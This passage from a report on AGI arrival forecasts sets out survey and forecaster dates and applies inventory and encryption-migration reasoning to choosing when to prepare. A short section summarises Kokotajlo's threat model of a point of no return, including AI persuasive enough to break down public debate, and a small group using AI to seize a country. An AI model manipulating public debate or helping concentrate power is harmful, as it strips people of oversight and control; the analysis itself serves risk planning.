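Surveys of AI researchers give similar dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A journal published the paper in October 2025, but the answers date from 2023. In a newer round from December 2024, the 50% date moved to 2042, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only 10% of the researchers invited to that round replied, and it probably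 under-represents staff at the leading companies, who now publish less.

ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that, in early 2026, the Metaculus crowd forecast for the more demanding "general" AI was about November 2033. That is more than a year later than in the older snapshot, but the longer trend is towards earlier dates. Ord notes in Forethought's essay that, within five years, the average forecast on the site went from about 50 years away to about five.

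Ord's own median for the arrival of "transformative AI" is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. The term here means AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and would double the speed of scientific and technological progress. Ord gave the same median in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), but could not rule out arrival within nine months. Ord expects a later date partly because even an extraordinarily intelligent system might start work like a brilliant new graduate, and could then need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

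The blogger Scott Alexander's forecast falls between Ord's and the AI Futures Project's. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he gives 2034 as his median date for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Forecast | Answers from | Milestone | Median | Other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |
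| Metaculus | Early 2026 | "General" AI | November 2033 | – |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | Could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 10% by about 2029 |
| Newer survey of AI researchers | December 2024 | Better and cheaper than humans at every task | 2042 | – |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Better and cheaper than humans at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
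| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Changing the milestone can move one person's forecast by a decade. Alexander gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. Alexander's forecast for deployment across the economy would therefore fall in the 2040s.

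Forecasts can depend even more on how a question is worded than on what it means. In the December 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2042, but to be able to automate every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, defines the second milestone as the point when machines *could be built* to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, although Sarma and colleagues treat it as also requiring economic deployment. Under the AI Impacts definition, very little of the 56-year gap can reflect a real difference between the milestones, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Most respondents probably didn't work out what their answers implied.

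Even when the milestone is nearly the same, two people who study the question closely can give medians 18 years apart. In November 2023, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has given a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

The institute's panel offers a broader measure because all its members answer the same questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if experts agreed on a definition, their forecasts would therefore still cover a wide range of dates.

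Some of the disagreement is related to where people work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers can see unreleased models, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

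The age of the forecasts explains some of the rest. The institute's panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and before METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing. But new evidence may not change the panel's forecasts much. Panellists who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 changed their answers only slightly, with the experts' average rising from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale.

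### Why the AI Futures Project keeps changing its dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their median forecasts for years, and AI Futures Project has collected them. The table gives their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, although the older forecasts used looser definitions. The April 2026 entries apply the group's reported shift of about a year and a half.

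| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The two forecasters' predictions were 31 years apart in 2021 and have been within about five years of each other since 2025. Nearly all of the convergence came from changes in Lifland's forecast. In 2022, Lifland reported having badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

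In December 2025 the group moved its forecasts to later dates, mainly because it had corrected its model of automated research and less because of new evidence, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Kokotajlo still felt intuitively that fully automated coding was less than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model. Some newspapers made the change look larger by comparing the group's old most likely year with its new median.

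By spring 2026, new models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached more than $2.5 billion a year in revenue nine months after its release. In response, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also nearly doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

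The November change in the forecast came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model forecast by Lifland and colleagues had put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November at under 4%. The group then tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Its full model, restricted to simulations that matched the new estimate, gave a median arrival date of February 2027.

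This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the calculations rely on data from Anthropic. They were also published quickly, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors. If METR's estimate turns out to be too high, the forecast dates will probably move later again.

### Forecasts that were too slow

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) checked 18 months of forecasts against events. Todd started with the numbers in his March 2025 article on AGI and the formal forecasts he made in August 2025 as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, then compared them with the forecasts of experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders.

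| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% reliability | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
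| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently solved one in September 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months.

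This is an informal exercise with a small sample. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and in the other two, progress was much faster than he predicted. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. The record therefore shows that people underestimated what AI can do and what customers would pay for it, but not how quickly it would change the economy.

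The mathematics forecast also casts doubt on the surveys of AI researchers. Respondents to the same December 2024 survey expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2042. Solving famous mathematical problems is one of those tasks, yet the median date for it was 12 years later.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, written in early 2026 by the team that wrote *AI 2027*, compares the pace of real events with the scenario's pace for each measurable prediction about 2025. It puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, with a range of 58 to 66% depending on how the categories are combined. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern compute, and the team did not want compute to dominate the result.

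At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid progress it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the estimated pace had risen to 70 to 90% by August 2026. The scenario also put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most. It had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

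This finding is compatible with Todd's assessment that *AI 2027* is among the most accurate forecasts he checked. The scenario described especially fast progress, so actual progress could be slower than it predicted and still faster than nearly everyone else forecast.

Bolder predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent forecasts by September 2026, and only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures include predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so this sample is weak evidence about careful forecasters. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own one-year forecasts, counted 33 hits, 13 partial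 hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts.

Two forecasts of very early AGI are still open. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, four as unresolved and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction specific enough to check and judged it unlikely to come true.

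A long-range forecast can fail because one input is wrong. Cotra's 2020 report was close on how much companies would spend and how much compute each dollar would buy. But it assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and a later review by Alexander put the true figure at about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, where much of the easy progress had already happened.

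### Whether benchmark success says anything about AGI

A forecaster who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores has shown a good understanding of how fast AI is improving. The date of AGI also depends on how much more AI has to improve, and short-term forecasts hardly test a forecaster's understanding of that.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, where they expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for a cybersecurity test was too low, at 62% against a result of 82%, and they expected about half of the revenue that the leading companies reached.

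People who expected AGI early and people who expected it late predicted benchmark results about equally well, so the accuracy of those predictions doesn't show who was right about AGI. Lifland and Erdil illustrate why, since they disagree less about future scores than about what high scores mean. Erdil can expect AI to pass every current test and still think that most remote work is decades from automation.

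Benchmark results can still be evidence against some late forecasts. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard test questions and having new ideas. That gap turned out to be small, at least in mathematics. People who expect late AGI because they think AI cannot make original discoveries should now expect it sooner. Those who expect it late because AI learns poorly from experience have less reason to change their forecasts, since mathematics hardly tests that ability.

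AI companies' revenue is a better guide to how useful their systems are than test scores, and it has grown faster than even forecasters who expect AGI early had predicted. But a company can earn a great deal from an assistant that still needs people to direct it.

### Ord's case for a wide distribution

Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that everyone should hold a broad distribution over AGI dates. Many intelligent and well-informed people have disagreed for years, using evidence and rules of thumb from fields that no one person can judge. Anyone with a narrow range must think that those who disagree are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, but Ord says that among equals they do about half the time.

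Many of these experts also have wide distributions. Ord cites leading forecasts from 2023, collected by Epoch AI, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Even Kokotajlo, famous for expecting AGI soon, has a wide distribution. Ord suggests averaging the distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable starting point.

The AI Futures Project says that most experts do not seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI, and the inconsistent survey answers support this. If so, a survey median of 2042 deserves much less weight than a forecast that someone has worked on for years. This is a good reason to ignore some of the late dates, but specialists such as Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree.

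People who expected slow progress have been wrong so often that it makes sense to move some probability earlier, but their record does not justify a narrower range of dates. The 2025 benchmark survey did not show that people who expected AGI soon were better forecasters. Most of the late forecasts cannot be proved wrong for years, so ignoring them now would favor early forecasts for being easier to test.

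METR's report on Anthropic, which came out after Ord published his forecasts, is much more direct evidence about automated research than anyone had before. Even the forecasters most impressed by it gave chances between 35 and 65% that AI would match top experts before 2028. They have moved much of their probability to earlier years but are still not confident about the year.

A wide distribution can still give specific probabilities. Ord's gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, which is enough to affect a government's plans.

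### What the record implies for the 10th percentile

Forecasters agree much more about the 10th percentile date than about the median. Grace and colleagues' respondents put the 10th percentile at 2027 and the median at 2047. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile in early 2026 was also 2027, and Ord's was about 2029. The institute's experts did not give a 10th percentile, but spreading their early probability evenly over the years to 2039 puts it at about 2033. The 10th percentiles of these forecasts are about six years apart, while the medians are more than 20 years apart.

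A planner can place the 10th percentile for AGI's arrival at the start of 2028 without fully believing the AI Futures Project. Suppose the planner gives the group's November forecast a weight of 20%, takes that forecast's chance of AGI before 2028 to be 50%, and assumes that every other forecaster puts the chance at zero. The combined chance is then 10%. To reach the same 10%, the planner would need a weight of 29% with the group's lowest estimate, 35%, or 15% with its highest, 65%.

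That calculation assumes nobody slows development. A 25% chance of a slowdown that pushed AGI past 2027 would reduce the 10% to 7.5%. Other forecasters give early arrival some chance, which would offset part of the reduction.

Past errors suggest that forecasters give too little probability to fast progress. An event to which Todd gave a 7% chance apparently happened more than a year before his deadline, and METR's estimate implies that an event to which the AI Futures Project gave a 4% chance also happened. These two cases are a reason not to push the 10th percentile later, although they do not prove a general bias, since people noticed them because they were surprising. The failed predictions of AI smarter than any human by 2025 do not contradict this, because an event with a 10% chance usually does not happen.

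A 10th percentile date between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029 fits this evidence. The earlier end suits a planner who trusts METR's estimate and counts AGI as arriving when a company first uses it internally. The later end suits one who doubts the estimate or expects governments to intervene. A planner who chose a date after 2030 would be more confident than Ord that AGI will not come early, even though Ord thinks it could easily be more than a decade away.

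## How early to be ready and when to begin

The date by which planners should be ready depends on how likely AGI is to arrive by then and on the consequences of being ready too late or too early. A 10% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 is therefore not enough on its own to set the deadline. Once planners have chosen a deadline, they can work out when to begin by subtracting the time that preparation will take.

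### Choosing a target date

Newspaper sellers have a similar problem, because they must order the day's papers before they know how many people will want one. They lose sales if they order too few and throw papers away if they order too many. In *Optimal Inventory Policy*, Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) worked out how much to order when demand is uncertain, and economists now call the simplest version the newsvendor rule. It is useful here because, as Arrow and colleagues noted, the same idea applies to reserves of staff and stand-by equipment as well as goods.

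With AGI, the unknown is the arrival date instead of the number of customers. Let *u* be the harm that the preparation would have prevented in each year that AGI exists but the preparation is unfinished. This may be much less than all the harm AGI does. Let *o* be the loss from each year in which the preparation is finished but AGI has not arrived, including upkeep, the lost benefit of spending the money elsewhere, and any damage from the preparation itself. Let *F* be the probability that AGI will have arrived by the target date.

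Suppose a planner considers moving the target date back by a month. There is a chance *F* that AGI has already arrived, in which case the delay adds a month of being unready. There is a chance 1 − *F* that it has not, in which case the delay saves a month of being ready too soon. Postponing therefore pays on average as long as *u* × *F* is smaller than *o* × (1 − *F*). Each postponement raises *F*, so the expected cost is lowest when the two amounts are equal:

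**u × F = o × (1 − F), which gives F = o ÷ (u + o)**

If a year of being unready is nine times as bad as a year of being ready too soon, *F* is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. Under the invented distribution from the start of the report, the target date is then the end of 2028. The table gives the results for other ratios.

| Cost of a year late : cost of a year early | Chance of arrival by the target date | Target date | Latest start, one-year project | Latest start, three-year project |
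|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 : 1 | 5% | End of 2027 | End of 2026 | End of 2024 |
| 9 : 1 | 10% | End of 2028 | End of 2027 | End of 2025 |
| 3 : 1 | 25% | End of 2030 | End of 2029 | End of 2027 |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | End of 2034 | End of 2033 | End of 2031 |
| 1 : 3 | 75% | Early 2048 | Early 2047 | Early 2045 |

The median is the best target only when being late and being early cost the same. Suppose being ready too soon costs $1 million a year and being unready costs $9 million a year. A planner who aimed for the end of 2034 would expect to lose $12.5 million more than one who aimed for the end of 2028. But missing the best date by only a year in either direction adds less than $0.4 million to the expected loss, so planners do not need a precise ratio of the two costs.

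The rule also uses only one point of the arrival distribution. A planner with a ratio of 9 to 1 needs the 10th percentile date, whether the later half of the probability falls around 2040 or 2080. This helps because forecasters agree much more about the 10th percentile than about the median.

Planners who pick the 10th percentile by convention are implicitly assuming that each month of being late does nine times as much harm as each month of being early. Arrow and colleagues made the same complaint about earlier inventory rules, which started from a chosen probability of running out without stating how much damage that would do. They accepted that organisations outside business can estimate such damage only roughly.

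The calculation assumes that losses build up steadily, but some could come all at once. For example, a thief needs to copy a model's weights only once. For a one-off loss, the planner can compare the cost of a year of readiness with the loss multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives that year. Under the invented distribution, the chance for 2027 is 5%. If the loss is 100 times the yearly cost of readiness, a year's delay saves one year's cost but carries an expected loss of five times that amount, so the planner should be ready immediately. If the loss is only ten times the yearly cost, the expected loss is half the amount saved, so the delay is worthwhile.

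### Subtracting the lead time

In the simplest model that Arrow and colleagues describe, a buyer facing a delivery delay orders the same amount, but earlier by the length of the delay. The start dates in the table follow the same rule.

Starting late is still worthwhile. If a three-year project with a ratio of 9 to 1 begins at the end of 2026, a year after its latest start date, it finishes at the end of 2029, when there is a 17.5% chance that AGI has already arrived. With the costs above, waiting one more year would add $1.1 million to the expected loss. Finishing a year faster would save less than $0.4 million, so it makes sense to begin immediately but not to spend $0.4 million or more on finishing a year sooner.

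Uncertainty about how long a project will take is a reason to start it earlier. Suppose a project is equally likely to take one year or five, for an average of three. With a ratio of 9 to 1, it should start eight months before a project that is certain to take three years, because the harm from finishing late is greater than the benefit of finishing early.

Real lead times are often longer than three years. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments want to hire them. If a government had waited until 2026 to start developing such experts, it could not have produced them in a year.

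Laws and public services are slow to change as well. Sarma and colleagues say that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can take from job to job need years of legislative and administrative work. Fixed schedules add to the delay even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that during the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The regulator may have waited because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

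### How encryption experts handle an unknown date

Security experts have spent more than a decade preparing for large quantum computers, whose arrival date, like AGI's, is unknown. Such a computer could do some calculations fast enough to break most of the public-key encryption that protects the internet. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that the world should replace this encryption before such a computer exists, and earlier still where information must stay secret for a long time.

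A simple test known as Mosca's inequality uses three lengths of time. Information must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and a quantum computer capable of breaking it is *z* years away. There is a problem if:

**x + y > z**

For example, when records must stay secret for ten years and replacing their encryption takes eight, a quantum computer that can break the old encryption could expose some of them if it arrives within 18 years. The ten years of secrecy count because attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

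In Mosca's inequality, *y* is the lead time, and *x* is how many years before the quantum computer arrives the work must be finished. The inequality treats *z*, the time until arrival, as a single number, but planners who do not know *z* can use the newsvendor rule to choose a percentile date. If each year of being late does nine times as much harm as each year of being early, they would finish replacing the encryption *x* years before the 10th percentile date for the quantum computer.

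The right *x* depends on what needs protecting. Digital signatures, which prove that a message or a piece of software is genuine, are safe until someone has a machine that can forge them, so their *x* is close to zero. But in some devices the part that checks signatures is difficult or impossible to update, so a slow start can make the work cost more as well as finish later. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to expensive hardware replacement later.

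Organisations preparing for quantum computers that could break current encryption have chosen different target dates for replacing it. In March 2026, Google brought its date forward to 2029 because of progress in quantum computing. Computer Weekly's *Google targets 2029 for post-quantum cyber readiness* reports that NIST, the American standards institute, plans to discourage many older methods from 2030 and proposes to disallow them by 2035. Britain's cybersecurity agency wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035.

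Migrating to quantum-safe encryption takes from several years to more than a decade, according to industry estimates in Techzine's *Google aims to complete quantum-safe encryption migration by 2029*. Adkins (2026), in *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography*, writes that Google has championed the change since 2015. If Google meets its 2029 target, the effort will have taken about 14 years, counting both persuasion and engineering.

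Organisations that adopt a new encryption method early may have to replace it if researchers later find a weakness. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard, and American agencies said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still recommends building systems that can change algorithms easily. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, it also asked operators to list where they use vulnerable encryption, which is useful whichever method they adopt.

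Some preparations for AGI also have to be in place some time (*x*) before it arrives. A competitor could steal an AI company's training methods today and use them to build AGI two years later, so improving security only when AGI arrives would be too late. In Computer Weekly's *Shrinking PQC timeline highlights immediate risk to data security*, Mark Pecen of the European standards body ETSI says the real concern is the data attackers are collecting now, regardless of when quantum computers arrive. When *x* and the time needed to prepare (*y*) are long enough, even people who disagree widely about how far away AGI is (*z*) should begin at once.

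### When the last chance comes before AGI

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that planners should plan around the point of no return, when people can no longer significantly reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before anyone deploys AGI, and long before AI controls anything.

Kokotajlo describes three scenarios. In the first, a company has a superhuman AI that it has not released, with no way to make it safe and too little time to persuade competitors who are about to build their own. In the second, weaker AI spreads through the economy and earns so much money that nobody can win political support for slowing down. In the third, AI becomes so good at persuasion that public debate breaks down and neither companies nor governments take the danger seriously. Only the first scenario requires AGI to exist already.

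If the last chance to introduce a safeguard comes a year before AGI, every date in the table moves a year earlier. With a ratio of 9 to 1, the target becomes the end of 2027, and a three-year project should have started at the end of 2024. Kokotajlo's scenarios do not establish how long before AGI that last chance will come. The scenario about money seems more plausible than it did in 2020 because companies now spend much more on AI, but opposition to AI could also grow.

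The bargaining power of AI researchers is a clearer example of something that disappears early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could form an organisation whose members refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The threat works only while employers need human researchers, and AI may automate most AI research before it matches experts in other fields.

Other deadlines, such as those for public services and support for workers, come after AGI's first deployment, so each preparation needs its own correction. People may also lose influence gradually, as Kokotajlo accepts. If they do, a safeguard that arrives a few months after its deadline would still be useful, though less so.

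### What planners can leave to later AI

Some preparations may be a waste of effort because AGI could do them better and faster. On one common view, planners should work only on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals people intend. If alignment fails, the other preparations will not matter, and if it succeeds, AI can solve the remaining problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that early work on some problems has little value. They say that if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, researchers gain little by searching harder for new drugs by hand, because their extra work matters only until the AI arrives. They also expect nanotechnology to come late enough that preparing for it now has little value, although they would like a few people to develop expertise.

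But some problems will come before AI can solve them. A small group could use AI of only moderate ability to take control of a country. Asking a more capable AI to restore the balance of power later would not help, because the group would control that AI too.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will be ahead. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it develops superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to make the promise. This may be the weakest of their examples, since they admit that such promises would be very hard to make credible.

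Human institutions may also be unable to keep up, even with excellent advice. If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and faster computers would not have given the two governments more time to trust each other. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

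To decide what to leave for later, planners can divide the lead time into work that AI could speed up and work that it could not. Suppose an international safety standard needs two years of research and one year of negotiation. If governments start only when AGI arrives, and AGI does the research in a month, the standard will take 13 months instead of three years. Finishing the research beforehand would save only one of those months, but governments might save a year if they could negotiate the main terms in advance.

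This reasoning works only if people can trust the AI's research. An early AGI may be weak at safety research, so that work is one of the riskier things to postpone.

Planners can also make AI's help available sooner. They could collect data to train AI for a particular job, or change government rules that prevent officials from using it. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models in 2025. Changing procurement rules and training staff takes time, and a better model would not speed this up.

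### Whether being late really costs more

The early dates in the table depend on the assumption that preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against this assumption. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, an unprepared government may face safety failures, confused regulation and the loss of its position to better-organised countries. If AGI arrives in 2050, a government that prepared for the early 2030s will have paid early for technical staff, testing equipment and monitoring, all of which are useful in the meantime.

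The argument against the assumption concerns rules more than equipment. Premature rules burden small firms and could make it harder to release open models. That could concentrate power in a few laboratories, one of the dangers planners want to avoid. Badly designed limits could also prevent people from using today's AI to defend themselves against attacks. Planners are likely to underestimate all these harms because they are spread over many people and years.

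Each argument is right about some preparations, so using a single ratio for all of them would be a mistake. A testing team that does useful work every year may have an *o* of zero or less, so under the newsvendor rule it should be in place as soon as possible. But if a year of having a strict licensing law too soon does half as much harm as a year of needing the law and not having it, the ratio is 2 to 1 and the target probability is one in three. The invented distribution reaches that probability in spring 2032, more than three years after the target date for a ratio of 9 to 1.

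Sarma and colleagues use different reasoning to reach a similar division. They recommend basing security and safety policies on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be substantially worse than building testing facilities too early. Support for workers can wait until job losses are measured, but the offices, funds and computer systems that deliver it must exist beforehand, so the deadline for building them is the earliest date workers may need them.

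The ratio is still a judgement, and people who want a particular policy can choose numbers that favour it. Publishing *u* and *o* with the target date would at least let others see which assumption they disagree with.

### When it pays to wait

Waiting can be valuable if better information is coming. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for projects that destroy a natural area. A developer who builds on a valley cannot restore it if it later turns out to be worth more untouched. Building now therefore has an added disadvantage, because it removes the chance to decide later with better information.

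A law that is hard to repeal has the same kind of cost. Suppose it would prevent $40 billion of harm if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, which has a 25% chance under the invented distribution, and would cost $4 billion if AGI arrives later. Passing it now is worth $7 billion on average:

**0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 4 = 7**

If the government could wait until it knew when AGI would arrive and still act in time, it would avoid the $4 billion cost whenever AGI came late. The law would then be worth $10 billion, which is $3 billion more than if it were passed now. But if the government got enough warning of an early arrival only half the time, waiting would be worth $5 billion, and passing the law now would be better. In this example, waiting is better only if the chance of enough warning is above 70%.

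Planners should therefore compare how much warning they expect with how long their preparations will take. Construction of a new data centre may give two years' notice of more compute, whereas a better training method may come with no notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people who wait for certainty to homeowners who try to buy insurance when they can already see smoke.

Failing to act can be as irreversible as acting. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delay in the valley case because the owner can always build next year. A government that misses the last chance to reach an agreement, or to secure a model before someone steals it, cannot do so later. When both choices are irreversible, the value of information can favour either acting or waiting.

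The best reason to wait may be that we would learn more about what to prepare for. In the Forethought essay, Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years before 2026, and that the leading companies, the main technologies and the political situation could all be different again by 2035. A detailed rule written for today's models might be useless by then. General skills and the ability to write new rules quickly would probably stay useful for longer.

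Preparations can usually be made in stages. A government can draft a law now and pass it later, or train inspectors before deciding exactly what they will inspect. Companies can make commitments that take effect only if a test finds a dangerous capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, apart from the cost of designing and running the tests, such commitments need not slow development until a test finds one. Each completed step shortens the remaining lead time, so the planner can wait longer before making the expensive decision.

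### Whether an enormous loss justifies any cost

Sarma and colleagues warn that the cost asymmetry, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. If AGI might kill everyone, the harm from being unready seems so large that no budget for preparing could be too high.

The newsvendor rule does not lead to this conclusion. As *u* grows, the target probability falls towards zero and the target date moves earlier, but no earlier than the present. An enormous loss is therefore a reason to begin a useful preparation immediately. It does not determine how much to spend, because the rule only sets the date for a preparation that the planner has already decided is worth having.

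To decide whether an extra measure is worth its cost, planners can estimate the loss it would prevent:

**value of a measure = chance that AGI arrives in the period × reduction in the chance of disaster × size of the loss**

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, the chance of early AGI is 10%, and a measure would reduce the chance of disaster by one in a million if AGI did arrive early. The measure is worth $10 million, so a planner should reject it if it costs $50 million, even though the possible loss is two million times as large. Planners who fund the most effective measures first will eventually reach ones that reduce the risk too little to be worth buying.

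This answer fails if someone treats the loss as literally infinite, since even the smallest reduction in risk would then have infinite value. Avoiding the smallest chance that the measure makes things worse, for example by concentrating power in one company, would also have infinite value, so the calculation can't show which choice is better.

A planner with a fixed budget can compare measures by how much each dollar reduces the chance of disaster. The size of the loss does not affect this comparison, because it is the same for every measure. But the comparison does not settle how large the budget should be. Someone who believed the loss was infinite would have to neglect everything else. Governments avoid this when they judge other risks by putting finite values on lives and damage.

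A disaster in 2040 could be as bad as one in 2028, so the size of the loss is a reason to prepare for both. But money that planners spend on the earlier date is not available for the later one. Planners need another reason to prioritise the earlier date, such as evidence that the same work would reduce the risk more if AGI came soon.

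## Whether work aimed at early arrival does more good

People and money used to prepare for one arrival date are not available for the others. How much good the preparation can be expected to do depends on the probability of that date and on leverage, which is how much good a unit of effort does if AGI arrives then. Under the invented distribution, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance of arriving between 2029 and 2055. Work that helps only in the early case is therefore a better choice than work that helps only in the later one only if its leverage is more than eight times as high.

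### Which work to do first

Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compared early and late work. Ord's main argument for waiting was "nearsightedness": people see distant problems less clearly than close ones. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may learn that another danger was worse, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

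Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. A movement training the wrong specialists benefits more the sooner it finds out. A skill learned early is useful for more years. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting could produce 100 hours of later work, until the movement ran out of people who were easy to interest. Some research has to be done in stages, so a larger team cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last point, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of two years at most.

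Ord concluded that the next decade should go mostly to setting direction, building skills and recruiting, with research on specific risks to follow. That suited forecasts of the time, which gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. That decade is now over, and by the same reasoning direct research looks better than recruiting for an early AGI, although recruiting still looks better for a late one. Researchers preparing for 2028 can see the problem fairly clearly because the system will probably resemble models they already use, and new recruits would have little time to recruit anyone else.

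### Why effort may count for more if AGI comes early

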